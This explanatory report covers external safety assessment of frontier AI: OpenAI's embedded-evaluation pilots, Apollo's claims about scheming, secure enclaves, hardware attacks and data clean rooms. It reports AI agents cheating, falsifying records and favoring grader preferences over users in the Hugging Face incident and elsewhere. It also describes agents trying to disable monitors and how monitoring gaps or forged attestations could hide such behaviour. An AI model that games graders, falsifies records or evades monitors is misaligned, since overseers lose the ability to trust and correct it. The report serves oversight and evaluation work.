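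Apollo argues, largely correctly, that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Most of the agents ran on the unreleased research model, so a pre-release test would have come too late or never happened. But the other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR's ordinary pre-release test of that model had found a record rate of cheating only weeks earlier. Testing the finished model gave some warning of the tendency to cheat, although it could not reveal that hundreds of agents would act on it together.

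Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI gives another reason to look at training itself. Apollo found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favor what the grader prefers over what users ask for, or over the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. An evaluator with several checkpoints, rather than only the final model, can see when such a change begins and look for its cause in the training data from that period.

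The pilot follows a plan that Apollo had already published. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence before it can safely keep building more advanced models:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
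3. The model never attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, the developer would detect it.

These claims depend on one another. A company might have no record of subversion during internal use because its models behaved well or because its monitors missed the bad cases, so the third claim is only as strong as the fourth. Good test results also mean less if training taught the model to behave well only when it expects to be graded. An outsider with the finished model can test the second claim and part of the fourth, but needs the developer's records to assess the rest.

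### OpenAI's case for a narrow scope

OpenAI's approach also starts from specific claims. In September it published principles for outside assessment, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts. The principles rest on two definitions, which Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, and it should name the risks and conditions it covers. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing the risks of an activity adequately. It must also state its assumptions, uncertainties and the remaining risk.

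An assessor can find that a claim about one training run is false, but "Is OpenAI safe?" is too vague for anyone to answer in six weeks. OpenAI also expects assessors to divide a safety case according to their expertise, so Transluce doesn't need the records that METR needs. This reduces what an attacker would get from a security breach at one assessor, like METR's in May.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also proposes assessments built around verifying or disproving developers' safety claims. The disagreement is about how many records are needed to test a claim. An assessor can use the records of one training run to determine whether it rewarded subversion. But properly testing the claim that models have never attempted subversion during internal use requires records from the whole company, because a single exception would disprove it.

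A narrow scope also works against one of OpenAI's aims. Ahmad wrote that access should let assessors "identify risks we may have missed". A company that missed a risk will probably not have listed the records that would reveal it, so an assessor needs some freedom to look beyond the list.

### The protocol, item by item

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* groups the rules under six headings. Apollo and Transluce have explained how several of them work in practice, and some of their terms differ.

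Under the first heading, "Scoping and iteration", Transluce can ask for more access as its work proceeds, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI's power to refuse protects trade secrets and stops assessors from taking up unlimited staff time, but it could also prevent an assessor from following a lead. For example, if Transluce found that a test had missed a kind of deception, it might ask for the training data to learn where the deception came from, and OpenAI could refuse. Transluce says it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

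Assessors work in a secure, on-site environment. OpenAI provides Transluce's staff with devices, computing infrastructure and a temporary workspace, which keeps sensitive transcripts off an outside group's servers. But the staff can use only some of their own tools and tests, so they may have to rebuild a method they already trust. A company that runs the computers could also, in principle, see what the assessors search for and anticipate their findings. Once the assessors have left, they may be unable to recheck a detail, as happened in the Hugging Face inquiry.

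Transluce takes disputes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. This lets an assessor bypass a manager who wants to suppress a bad result, and lets the company settle disagreements without revealing secrets. However, every step is within OpenAI's organization, and appeals take time. A two-week wait for a ruling on access would use up a third of Transluce's pilot.

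The rules on employee discussions are the most restrictive for Apollo. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish information from any employee discussion unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in an attestation.

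Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. If Apollo has the monitor's logs, it can check the dates and publish the finding. If the logs are out of scope, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it is not allowed to report the shutdown. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors and honest mistakes, since one employee may not know that a backup monitor was running. But it also lets OpenAI block publication of the kind of information it has most reason to withhold.

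The fifth heading covers conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period normally bars someone from certain jobs for a time after an assignment. It can stop an assessor from taking secrets to a competitor, and makes them less likely to soften a report in the hope of a job at the company. Both concerns are realistic in such a small field. Mikita Balesni, for example, was a founding member of Apollo before joining OpenAI. Companies can have conflicts of interest too. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined.

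OpenAI also reviews and approves each Transluce staff member, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any developer would want to do this before giving outsiders access to unreleased models. But OpenAI could use one of these grounds to reject a persistent critic, and long cooling-off periods could discourage the best researchers from taking part.

The last heading covers publication and "responsible disclosure periods". The phrase comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually gives the owner time to fix it before telling the public. OpenAI's September principles likewise call for time to fix problems that assessors find before publication. A delay makes sense if an assessor has found a way to defeat a safeguard, but less sense if the finding is that OpenAI's managers ignored a warning, because publishing that would not help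 an attacker.

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. OpenAI can ask Apollo for similar redactions, even of the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. That restriction is valuable, but it depends on OpenAI's motive, which is hard to prove when a passage is both confidential and embarrassing.

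Transluce has also agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is the most serious restriction in its pilot. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in hiding its unreleased models' abilities from competitors, but Apollo expects some of the worst risks to come from internal use. If Transluce had been testing the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, it could not have published what it found. The Safety and Security Committee will get the unredacted findings, so someone with authority over the company's safety will at least know about such a problem.

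### Meta-transparency

OpenAI also agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. Apollo's two planned reports will each describe its methods and conclusions and list the questions it could not assess.

Readers need this information because a sentence such as "We found no sign that training rewarded subversion" can mean very different things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that one of ten training stages rewarded subversion, with each stage equally likely. An assessor with a perfect test checks some of the stages and finds nothing.

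| Stages checked | Reader's remaining estimate that training rewarded subversion |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 47 percent |
| 5 of 10 | 33 percent |
| 9 of 10 | 9 percent |

The assessor could truthfully write the same sentence in all three cases. A reader who didn't know how many stages the assessor had checked might take a nearly worthless result as strong reassurance. The company would then have a reason to grant as little access as possible, since it could get the same good publicity with less risk of a bad finding.

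Meta-transparency includes a redaction statement and also lets Apollo tell readers about records that OpenAI never provided. Transluce has a similar arrangement and will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

An assessor can use this right to warn readers that "OpenAI declined to show us the monitoring logs," but it still won't know what the logs contain.

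### The September pledge and the dispute over scope

Many AI safety researchers consider the pilots much weaker than what Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the pilots' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None had access to OpenAI's internal Slack. She said interviews and Slack messages matter because they show outsiders what they have failed to ask about.

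Transluce, which has an incentive to present its own pilot favorably, says its access "is not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but thought the company appeared to be retreating from Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge.

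OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Ahmad said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, choosing those that mattered most for testing important safety claims.

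That is a reasonable defense of starting small. Giving four outside groups access to every internal system on the first day would be risky, and Transluce also describes its pilot as a first step. But the defense doesn't address the complaint about the pledge. An ordinary employee doesn't need the company's permission to have a substantive conversation with a colleague. Altman could have promised a limited trial, but he promised something that sounded much closer to the access METR has at Anthropic.

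In early December, the argument shifted from the announcement to the access Apollo was getting. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" the company had intended to give. He said OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions during ongoing talks (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

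OpenAI's announcement had offered Apollo "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints" for the first stage alone. Access to one part of one model's training would be much less than that. Chen's word "initial" suggests that OpenAI may have planned to widen the access later, which could explain some of the disagreement. But the pilot lasts only four months, and an assessor has little time to study new records received in the last month. Outsiders can't tell whose reading is correct without seeing the agreement.

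Nightingale agreed with Apollo, writing in a memo that the access was insufficient to assess the claims in Apollo's scope. Von Arx founded Nightingale, so the memo is not an independent second opinion. On the claim about internal use, at least, Nightingale is clearly right if Meinke's description is accurate, because the records of one model's training don't show what other models did when used internally. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

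Meinke's complaint is also an early example of why an assessor needs to be able to discuss the conditions it works under. Readers learned about the problem months before Apollo's final report, while OpenAI could still change the scope. Chen's irritation shows why an assessor that wants to be invited back might keep such complaints private, even if its contract lets it publish them.

### The dismissed researchers

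Employees who spoke to the new assessors also had a recent reason to be careful. On October 1, Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* that the company had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face inquiry, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the incident. Wang had helped lead the program that writes OpenAI's safety cases.

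OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that the three safety researchers broke its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. It accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety evaluation organization without following the set procedures, according to 机器之心's *被OpenAI解雇后，三名安全研究员联名公开信曝光内幕* (2026).

In an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other advisory bodies, the researchers said they had acted in line with OpenAI's mission and "within the working norms of the time", when the company encouraged staff to draw on the expertise of independent safety organizations (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). They denied being the source of a leak to The Information. The letter also warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak and could no longer tell which conduct might get them fired.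 OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

Both accounts could be largely true. Researchers working with outsiders on an urgent investigation may have got used to sharing things informally, and this may have broken a written rule that nobody had been enforcing. If so, the important questions are what they shared, whether managers knew, and whether anyone had warned them to stop. Outsiders can't answer these questions because the evidence is confidential. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in enforcing its rules, since it can't safely admit assessors if each employee decides what those assessors may see. But firing people for something their managers had tolerated would be a harsh way to introduce a stricter rule.

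Nolan (2026) argued in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, took the firings as evidence in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that letting the companies regulate themselves is dangerous. Those conclusions don't depend on whether the three researchers broke a rule. Even a justified dismissal can frighten other employees if the company can't or won't explain where the limits are.

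OpenAI's whistleblower protections don't clearly solve this. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* prohibits retaliation and recognizes employees' right to report to government agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, but an embedded assessor is not a government agency. Employees can also report concerns anonymously through a company hotline, but the reports go to OpenAI's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams.

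The November protocol makes the rules clearer for staff on the approved list, who now have permission to talk to assessors. It may make other employees more reluctant to talk, because the assessors must bring in OpenAI before a serious conversation can begin. When Apollo asks the company to confirm an employee's statement under the attestation rule, managers may also be able to guess who made it, especially if only a few people knew the information. An engineer who remembers the October firings could reasonably decide to answer the assessors' questions narrowly and volunteer nothing. OpenAI could reduce that fear by telling staff in writing which subjects they may discuss and promising not to punish anyone for answering assessors honestly.

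## Secure enclaves: testing a model when neither side shows its secrets

In the arrangements described so far, one side always holds some of the other's secrets. METR stored transcripts from unreleased models on its own platform, and OpenAI's embedded assessors work on the company's devices, so OpenAI could in principle watch what they search for. A secure enclave can avoid this because it shields its contents from the machine's operator. The developer loads a model into the enclave, and the reviewer loads a test. The enclave runs the test and releases only what both sides agreed in advance to release.

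### Why the reviewer needs privacy too

Bucknall and colleagues note that developers increasingly guard a model's weights because of national security as well as cost. Reviewers have good reason to worry that their test questions will leak into training. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in the training of roughly half of 31 models, as well as a finding that leaks inflate scores more as models get larger.

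Suppose a model responds safely to 80 percent of dangerous prompts. Then 30 percent of a test's prompts leak into its training, and it learns to respond safely to all of those. Its score on the test rises from 80 to 86 percent (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 80), but the model is no safer with prompts it hasn't seen.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), writing for Google DeepMind in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that contracts and systems that log nothing have long kept outsiders' prompts confidential. But even an honest company can accidentally leak them if an old log ends up in a later training set.

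Keeping a test secret also lets a reviewer use it again. For its safety test, AILuminate, the industry consortium MLCommons kept a reserve of prompts that no model had processed.

### How an enclave works

A company that rents out computers can normally read everything on them. It can also run a different program from the one its customer requested and return false results. Enclaves are meant to prevent both.

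Secure enclaves use encryption to prevent others from reading their data. When an enclave starts, the chip generates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The key stays in dedicated hardware that no software can read, and the chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. Someone who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

Encryption doesn't help if the program inside the enclave sends the test questions to the developer, so the parties also need to know which program is running. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware that starts the machine up to the application, the previous layer computes a hash of the new one. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if even one character of the file changes. Engineers call these hashes measurements.

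The chip then signs the measurements with a private key, which it derives from secret numbers the manufacturer burned into it. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that the signature came from a genuine chip. The signed statement is called a remote attestation.

Before sending anything secret, each party checks the signature and compares the measurements with the ones it expects. It also checks that the attestation contains a random number it has just supplied, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation. A party can check which software a measurement stands for by rebuilding that software from its public source code and comparing the hashes. This works only if the build process produces an identical file every time.

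The attestation also includes a public encryption key that the enclave created when it started. In the protocol from *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the developer encrypts the model with one key, encrypts that key with the enclave's public key, and sends both. Only the enclave that produced the attestation can decrypt them, so the developer releases the model's key only to code it has approved.

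Both parties still have to trust the chipmaker. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's enclaves, lists what users must assume, including that AMD built no backdoor into the chip, keeps its root keys secure and wrote firmware without exploitable flaws. It also warns that attestation proves which code loaded, "not that the code is correct". If the approved program has a bug that leaks the prompts, the attestation will still be valid.

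### Hiding the code as well as the data

Trask and colleagues explain the idea with two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They could launch an enclave with a short open-source program that compares two numbers, names the richer person and deletes everything. Both would read the program, check the attestation and send their balances.

An AI evaluation is harder because the programs themselves contain secrets. The code that runs a model can reveal the model's design, and the code that grades the answers can reveal what the reviewer is looking for. Each side wants to keep some of its code private but shouldn't approve the other's code without being able to inspect it.

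Each side can black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. The list might contain the mathematical operations of PyTorch, an open-source AI library. Adding two arrays of numbers can't send anything over a network, so a reviewer can approve a hidden sequence of such operations. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts use only functions on the list.

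The table follows one evaluation through PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined that manages the submissions and approvals.

| Step | What the developer sees | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| One party launches the enclave | The attestation | The attestation |
| Each side may upload a mock version of its material | A fake test in the right format | A fake model that accepts the same kind of input |
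| Each side uploads its real material and code | Its own model and code | Its own test and code |
| Each side reviews the other's code | The grading code, with approved parts hidden | The model's code, with approved parts hidden |
| Both approve, and the enclave runs the test | No prompts or responses | No weights |
| The enclave releases the result | Whatever both agreed it should receive | Whatever both agreed it should receive |
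| The enclave shuts down | No copy of the test | No copy of the model |

The only special power held by the party that launches the enclave is the ability to turn it off. If the developer launches it, the developer can therefore still end the reviewers' access at any time.

The two sides need to take the most care when agreeing on which results each will receive. A single score reveals very little about the prompts, but a model's full responses often repeat the question, so a developer that received them could reconstruct much of the test. The reviewer can usually receive the responses safely, although Schnabl and colleagues note that a determined user may be able to extract some information about a model from its answers.

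### The 2024 pilot

OpenMined tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. They used an NVIDIA H100 and an AMD processor in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The H100 was the first GPU (the type of chip that runs most large AI models) with an enclave. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues write in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that, to their knowledge, this was the first practical test of H100 enclaves for AI evaluation across two organizations.

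The test used stand-ins for both sides' secrets. GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, replaced Anthropic's private models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions, replaced the institute's confidential tests. A researcher wrote evaluation code using mock versions of the model and the questions. The two organizations reviewed the code, approved it and received a shared log of every action. The enclave then ran the evaluation, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

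With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4 percent. People spent the rest writing, reviewing and approving. The slowdown from the GPU enclave itself is under 5 percent, according to NVIDIA's own measurements, cited in the 2024 report.

The pilot showed that two organizations could agree on a computation and run it. But the researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would want to hide. Participants also found the technical detail hard to follow, and some wanted something as simple as the lock icon that shows a web connection is secure. Because the pilot only put five questions to GPT-2, it couldn't show whether a company's security team would trust the system with a valuable model.

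### The Gemini evaluation

In the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind let two outside groups test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights are private. One was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit launched in January by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. The other was Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

AVERI used reserve prompts from AILuminate on subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither group could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

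| | 2024 pilot | AVERI's evaluation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, private weights |
| Test | Five rows of a public biology set | Unused AILuminate prompts |
| Hardware | One H100 with an AMD processor | One H100 with an Intel processor |
| Cloud operator | Microsoft, which was neither developer nor reviewer | Google, the model's developer |
| Who received the output | The researcher who started the job | AVERI, which decrypted and graded the responses |

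The joint technical report doesn't give the number of prompts or a score. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) states that AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale numbers. The public therefore learned that the method worked, but not how safe Gemini is. Withholding the results was the parties' choice rather than a requirement of the enclave, since an overall score would not have revealed the prompts or the weights.

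The model was also only modestly sensitive. Google had released Flash-Lite for general use a year earlier as the fastest and cheapest model in its family, and anyone could already send it prompts. Still, unlike the 2024 pilot, this one put real weights and real reserve prompts at risk.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the setup fell short of their own design. Rewriting the model's code to use only open-source functions would have been too much work, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all of the code or rely on the approved list to constrain it. Nobody outside Google could reproduce the individual builds of the operating system, because building them requires private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

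These gaps matter more in combination. Enclaves are supposed to make cheating impossible unless the cloud operator and the chipmaker work together. Here Google developed the model, operated the cloud and ran the service that vouched for the enclave, so it could in principle have approved a false attestation. Google could not have seen the test prompts without deliberate deception, but this is a weaker guarantee than Isaac and colleagues' statement that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

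Even so, that improves on a promise not to keep logs. It protects against accidental leaks, which may be the more common problem, and there is no sign that Google tried to cheat. AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts free use of models from Google DeepMind and other developers. The technical report's 30 authors all belong to organizations involved in the project, and half list Google as an affiliation.

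Coordination was the main burden in both pilots. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review, rather than computing, now limit the method. The next technical problem is handling the largest models, which need many GPUs. According to the 2024 report, the timing of messages between those GPUs could reveal how a system works.

### Attacks on enclaves

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on Intel and AMD enclaves, which are also called trusted execution environments (TEEs). The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack needs a device made from ordinary electronics for less than $1,000. An attacker with physical access to a server inserts the device between the processor and the memory and records the encrypted data passing through.

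*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces this attack and a similar one, Battering RAM, to the way current chips encrypt memory. If the key stays the same, identical data at the same address produces identical encrypted text. An observer can therefore see when a value repeats, even without being able to read it. The TEE.fail researchers used such patterns to recover secret keys.

Some of these were attestation keys from fully updated machines. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected computer pass as a genuine enclave. A reviewer could then carry out every check correctly and still send the test to a machine that the developer can read. The researchers also showed that the stolen keys could defeat the protections of NVIDIA's GPU enclaves. The Gemini evaluation relied on both Intel's and NVIDIA's enclave technology.

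Neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations, according to SC Media. Both companies exclude physical attacks of this kind from the threats their enclaves are meant to stop. A complete fix would require changes to the processor's encryption hardware, so a software update would not be enough. AMD has addressed parts of the problem, but TEE.fail worked even with Ciphertext Hiding, one of AMD's newer defenses, turned on.

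*TEE Anchor* gives the usual reassurance that cloud companies guard their data centers well. That is a good reason for a developer to trust an enclave in a neutral company's data center, but it helps a reviewer much less when the developer owns the data center. AVERI was protecting its prompts from Google, which controlled physical access to the server.

Google seems very unlikely to secretly modify a server to steal test prompts for a year-old budget model. The risk is more serious for the evaluations that Isaac and colleagues consider most important, such as government cybersecurity tests, whose questions could reveal what a government knows. Moving the enclave to a neutral cloud would protect those questions better, but the developer would then have to send its weights to another company, quite possibly a competitor.

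Some attacks don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret seed behind a chip's attestation key. Trask and colleagues argue that a machine can't misreport its firmware version, because the signing key depends on that version. Anyone with the seed should be able to derive the key for any version, which defeats this protection on the affected chips. The Gemini evaluation used an Intel processor, so this attack did not apply to it.

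Researchers have also attacked enclaves through side channels, which reveal secrets through indirect signs such as timing or patterns in encrypted data. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites TDXploit, a 2025 attack that runs an Intel enclave one step at a time and monitors how it uses the processor's cache. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights from enclaves by observing patterns in their encrypted memory, so developers also have reason to be cautious.

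An enclave's security depends on both encryption and chips. The mathematics of the encryption has held up, but researchers keep finding flaws in the chips, so Trask and colleagues go too far when they say their method provides "cryptographic guarantees". Stealing a test or a model from an enclave is much harder than copying a log file, but an enclave should not be the only protection for material that would be dangerous if it leaked.

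### Proving which test ran on which model

In the Gemini evaluation, the enclave kept each party's secrets from the other, but it gave the public no way to verify a result. Schnabl and colleagues designed Attestable Audits to make public verification possible. Their protocol proves that a stated test, run on a stated model, produced a stated score.

A reviewer and a regulator first agree on the audit code and the questions. The reviewer loads them into an enclave, the developer loads the model, and the enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted area where neither side's code can interfere with the rest of the system. It then signs an attestation that can be written as

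A(M, AC, AD → R)

where M is the hash of the model, AC and AD are the hashes of the audit code and data, and R is the result. The enclave publishes this in a public log. Anyone can check that the result belongs to that exact model and test, but the hashes don't reveal the weights or the questions.

A company could still publish a good result for one model and give its customers another. To prevent this, in the protocol's last step, the developer runs the model for users inside an enclave. The enclave first compares the model's hash with the one in the log, and runs the model only if they match. Each answer comes with an attestation linking it to the audited model.

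The researchers built a prototype with Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and Llama-3.1-8B, a small downloadable model. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarizing and toxic conversation. The enclaves could not use a GPU and had little memory, so the researchers used a version of the model compressed to 4 bits per weight and ran it on an ordinary processor.

| | Processor with enclave | Processor without enclave | GPU without enclave |
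|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

By the prices in the paper's table, the enclave run cost about 48 times as much as GPU inference. The paper puts the cost at 21.7 times, but that figure matches the run without an enclave. Most of the extra cost came from using an ordinary processor, since the enclave itself only roughly doubled the price. Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves on GPUs to bring the overhead down to perhaps five times, and NVIDIA's figure for the H100 is far lower.

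The use of a compressed model is a bigger weakness, because the protocol can prove that the compressed version came from the original but not that the two behave alike. The GPU run, which used the uncompressed model, was 7.5 percentage points more accurate. An attested safety score for a compressed copy is therefore only indirect evidence about the model that people use. GPU enclaves remove this problem for models small enough to fit on one GPU.

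Attestation also doesn't stop a developer from reporting only its best result. Trask and colleagues cite a company that tested 27 private variants of its models on a public ranking and then published the top scorer. Requiring every audit to appear in a public log would expose this, but a developer could still practice privately on similar questions beforehand. Keeping the real questions secret makes that practice less useful.

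To reduce reliance on one chipmaker, Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several makers. This makes the result more credible but puts the secrets at greater risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three kinds of enclave independently has a 10 percent chance of being broken. The chance that all three attestations are unreliable is 0.1 percent, but the chance that at least one enclave leaks the model or the test rises to 27 percent.

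### Running approved code on private transcripts

Enclaves work best for fixed tests because both sides have to approve the code before it runs. A reviewer with a list of prompts and a grading method knows in advance what to ask for, but someone investigating an incident usually doesn't. During the Hugging Face inquiry, the reviewers learned what to look for by reading and discovered the falsified records only on their third visit.

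Approval also takes time. In the 2024 pilot, the human part of the process took almost 27 minutes for a very simple job. At that rate, 100 follow-up questions would require about 45 hours of joint meetings, and a real developer would probably take longer over code that touched sensitive transcripts.

Agents are hard to test in an enclave for a similar reason. They often need tools and internet access, but an enclave's safety depends on limiting what can leave it. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make hacking tests safer, because a model that altered its surroundings would cause a mismatch with the attestation and halt the machine. But attestation normally records the software as it loads, so the enclave would need to keep measuring the software to detect later changes.

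An enclave could still help with part of a transcript review. The developer would load its transcripts, and the reviewer would load a classifier, a program that checks whether each one shows a certain behavior. After both sides approved the code, the enclave would run the classifier and release the number of matches. The reviewer would not see the transcripts, and the developer would not learn exactly what the reviewer was looking for.

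Apollo Research has proposed a similar arrangement. According to MINT Research, Apollo suggested starting with pilots in which an outside evaluator writes the grading prompts and the developer runs them on its own training records. Apollo also suggested letting evaluators study large amounts of raw chain of thought on developer-controlled machines that limit how fast data can leave. An enclave would add a way to hide the grading prompts and prove that the developer had run them unchanged.

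The count alone could be almost meaningless, though. Suppose a developer has 1 million internal transcripts, and in 10 of them an agent tries to disable a monitor. A classifier that catches 90 percent of the real cases and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others would report about 1,009 matches, of which only 9 are real. Someone has to read the flagged transcripts to find those 9. The two sides could agree to let the reviewer do this on site, which would expose about one transcript in a thousand.

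The developer could also leave out the worst transcripts before loading the rest. An attestation can show which records the classifier examined, but not whether they were complete. If the developer published a hash of each day's logs as it recorded them, the enclave could check that nobody had removed or changed anything since. This would not reveal a transcript that the developer had never logged.

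Computing power is another limit. The Hugging Face inquiry relied on far more AI analysis than the single GPU in the Gemini evaluation could provide. A simpler classifier would need less computing power but would miss more.

Each approved program also reveals a little about the records. If a reviewer counts the matches in all the transcripts and then in all but one, the difference shows whether the omitted transcript matched, even though the reviewer never read it. An enclave would run both programs as instructed, so the agreement also needs rules about combinations of results, such as the query limits and added noise that data clean rooms use.

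## Data clean rooms: asking questions of records without seeing them

A data clean room is a system in which outsiders run approved queries on private data and receive only permitted results. For example, a reviewer could learn how often a chatbot gave toxic answers last month without reading anyone's conversations. Beers and Toner suggest using clean rooms this way for any AI system's logs. Most experience so far comes from social media, where researchers wanted to study recommendation algorithms and companies wanted to protect their users' data.

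### How a query becomes a result

Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether a chatbot refuses medical questions more often in Spanish than in English. The developer puts the real conversations on a server it controls and gives the reviewer mock data in the same format. The reviewer writes a program to count the refusals in each language and debugs it on the mock data.

The reviewer then submits the program with an explanation of the question. The developer's staff check that the program does what the explanation describes and that its output won't reveal too much. If they approve it, the server runs the program on the real conversations and returns two percentages.

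Mock data help a reviewer find programming errors, but they rarely contain the surprises of real data. If 5 percent of the real conversations have no language label, the program may silently leave them out. The reviewer can't look at those conversations to find out why, and each new attempt needs another approval.

A clean room protects the developer's records with contracts, software and staff, without the special hardware of an enclave. The developer sees the reviewer's program and could alter it or the data, and no chip certifies which program ran. A clean room therefore suits reviewers who don't mind revealing their questions and trust the developer to run them honestly.

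OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* uses "data clean room" more narrowly, for a system that opens data for a fixed period and then deletes all data and code. OpenMined presents its own remote queries as an alternative to such clean rooms.

### Two counts that reveal one person

Even a simple count can expose someone through what is called a differencing attack. Suppose a company's 5,000 employees use a chatbot, and a reviewer asks how many of them discussed depression with it. The answer is 212. The reviewer asks again, leaving out women over 60 in the legal department, and the answer is 211. If only one employee fits that description, the reviewer now knows that she discussed depression. Each answer looks harmless on its own because it covers thousands of people.

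One common defense is a minimum group size. If the system refuses to report any count below 10, the reviewer can't ask about the woman directly, but the system will still report both 212 and 211. *Fairness, Transparency, Privacy in AI at LinkedIn* (Kenthapadi, 2018) describes another way around the rule. An attacker who wants to know whether someone clicked on an advertisement creates nine fake profiles that match the person's description and has all nine click. If the system reports 10 clicks, the person clicked too.

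Rounding to the nearest 10 would turn both 212 and 211 into 210. But if the true counts were 215 and 214, they would become 220 and 210, and the difference would be visible again. Limiting the number of queries doesn't solve the problem, since the attack needs only two. The system could refuse queries that are too similar to earlier ones, but two reviewers with separate accounts could each run one of the two queries and compare their answers.

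### Differential privacy

Differential privacy addresses the problem by adding random noise to every answer. Let D be a set of records, and let D′ be the same set without one person. A system M that answers queries is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. In other words, including any one person can change the probability of an answer by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy.

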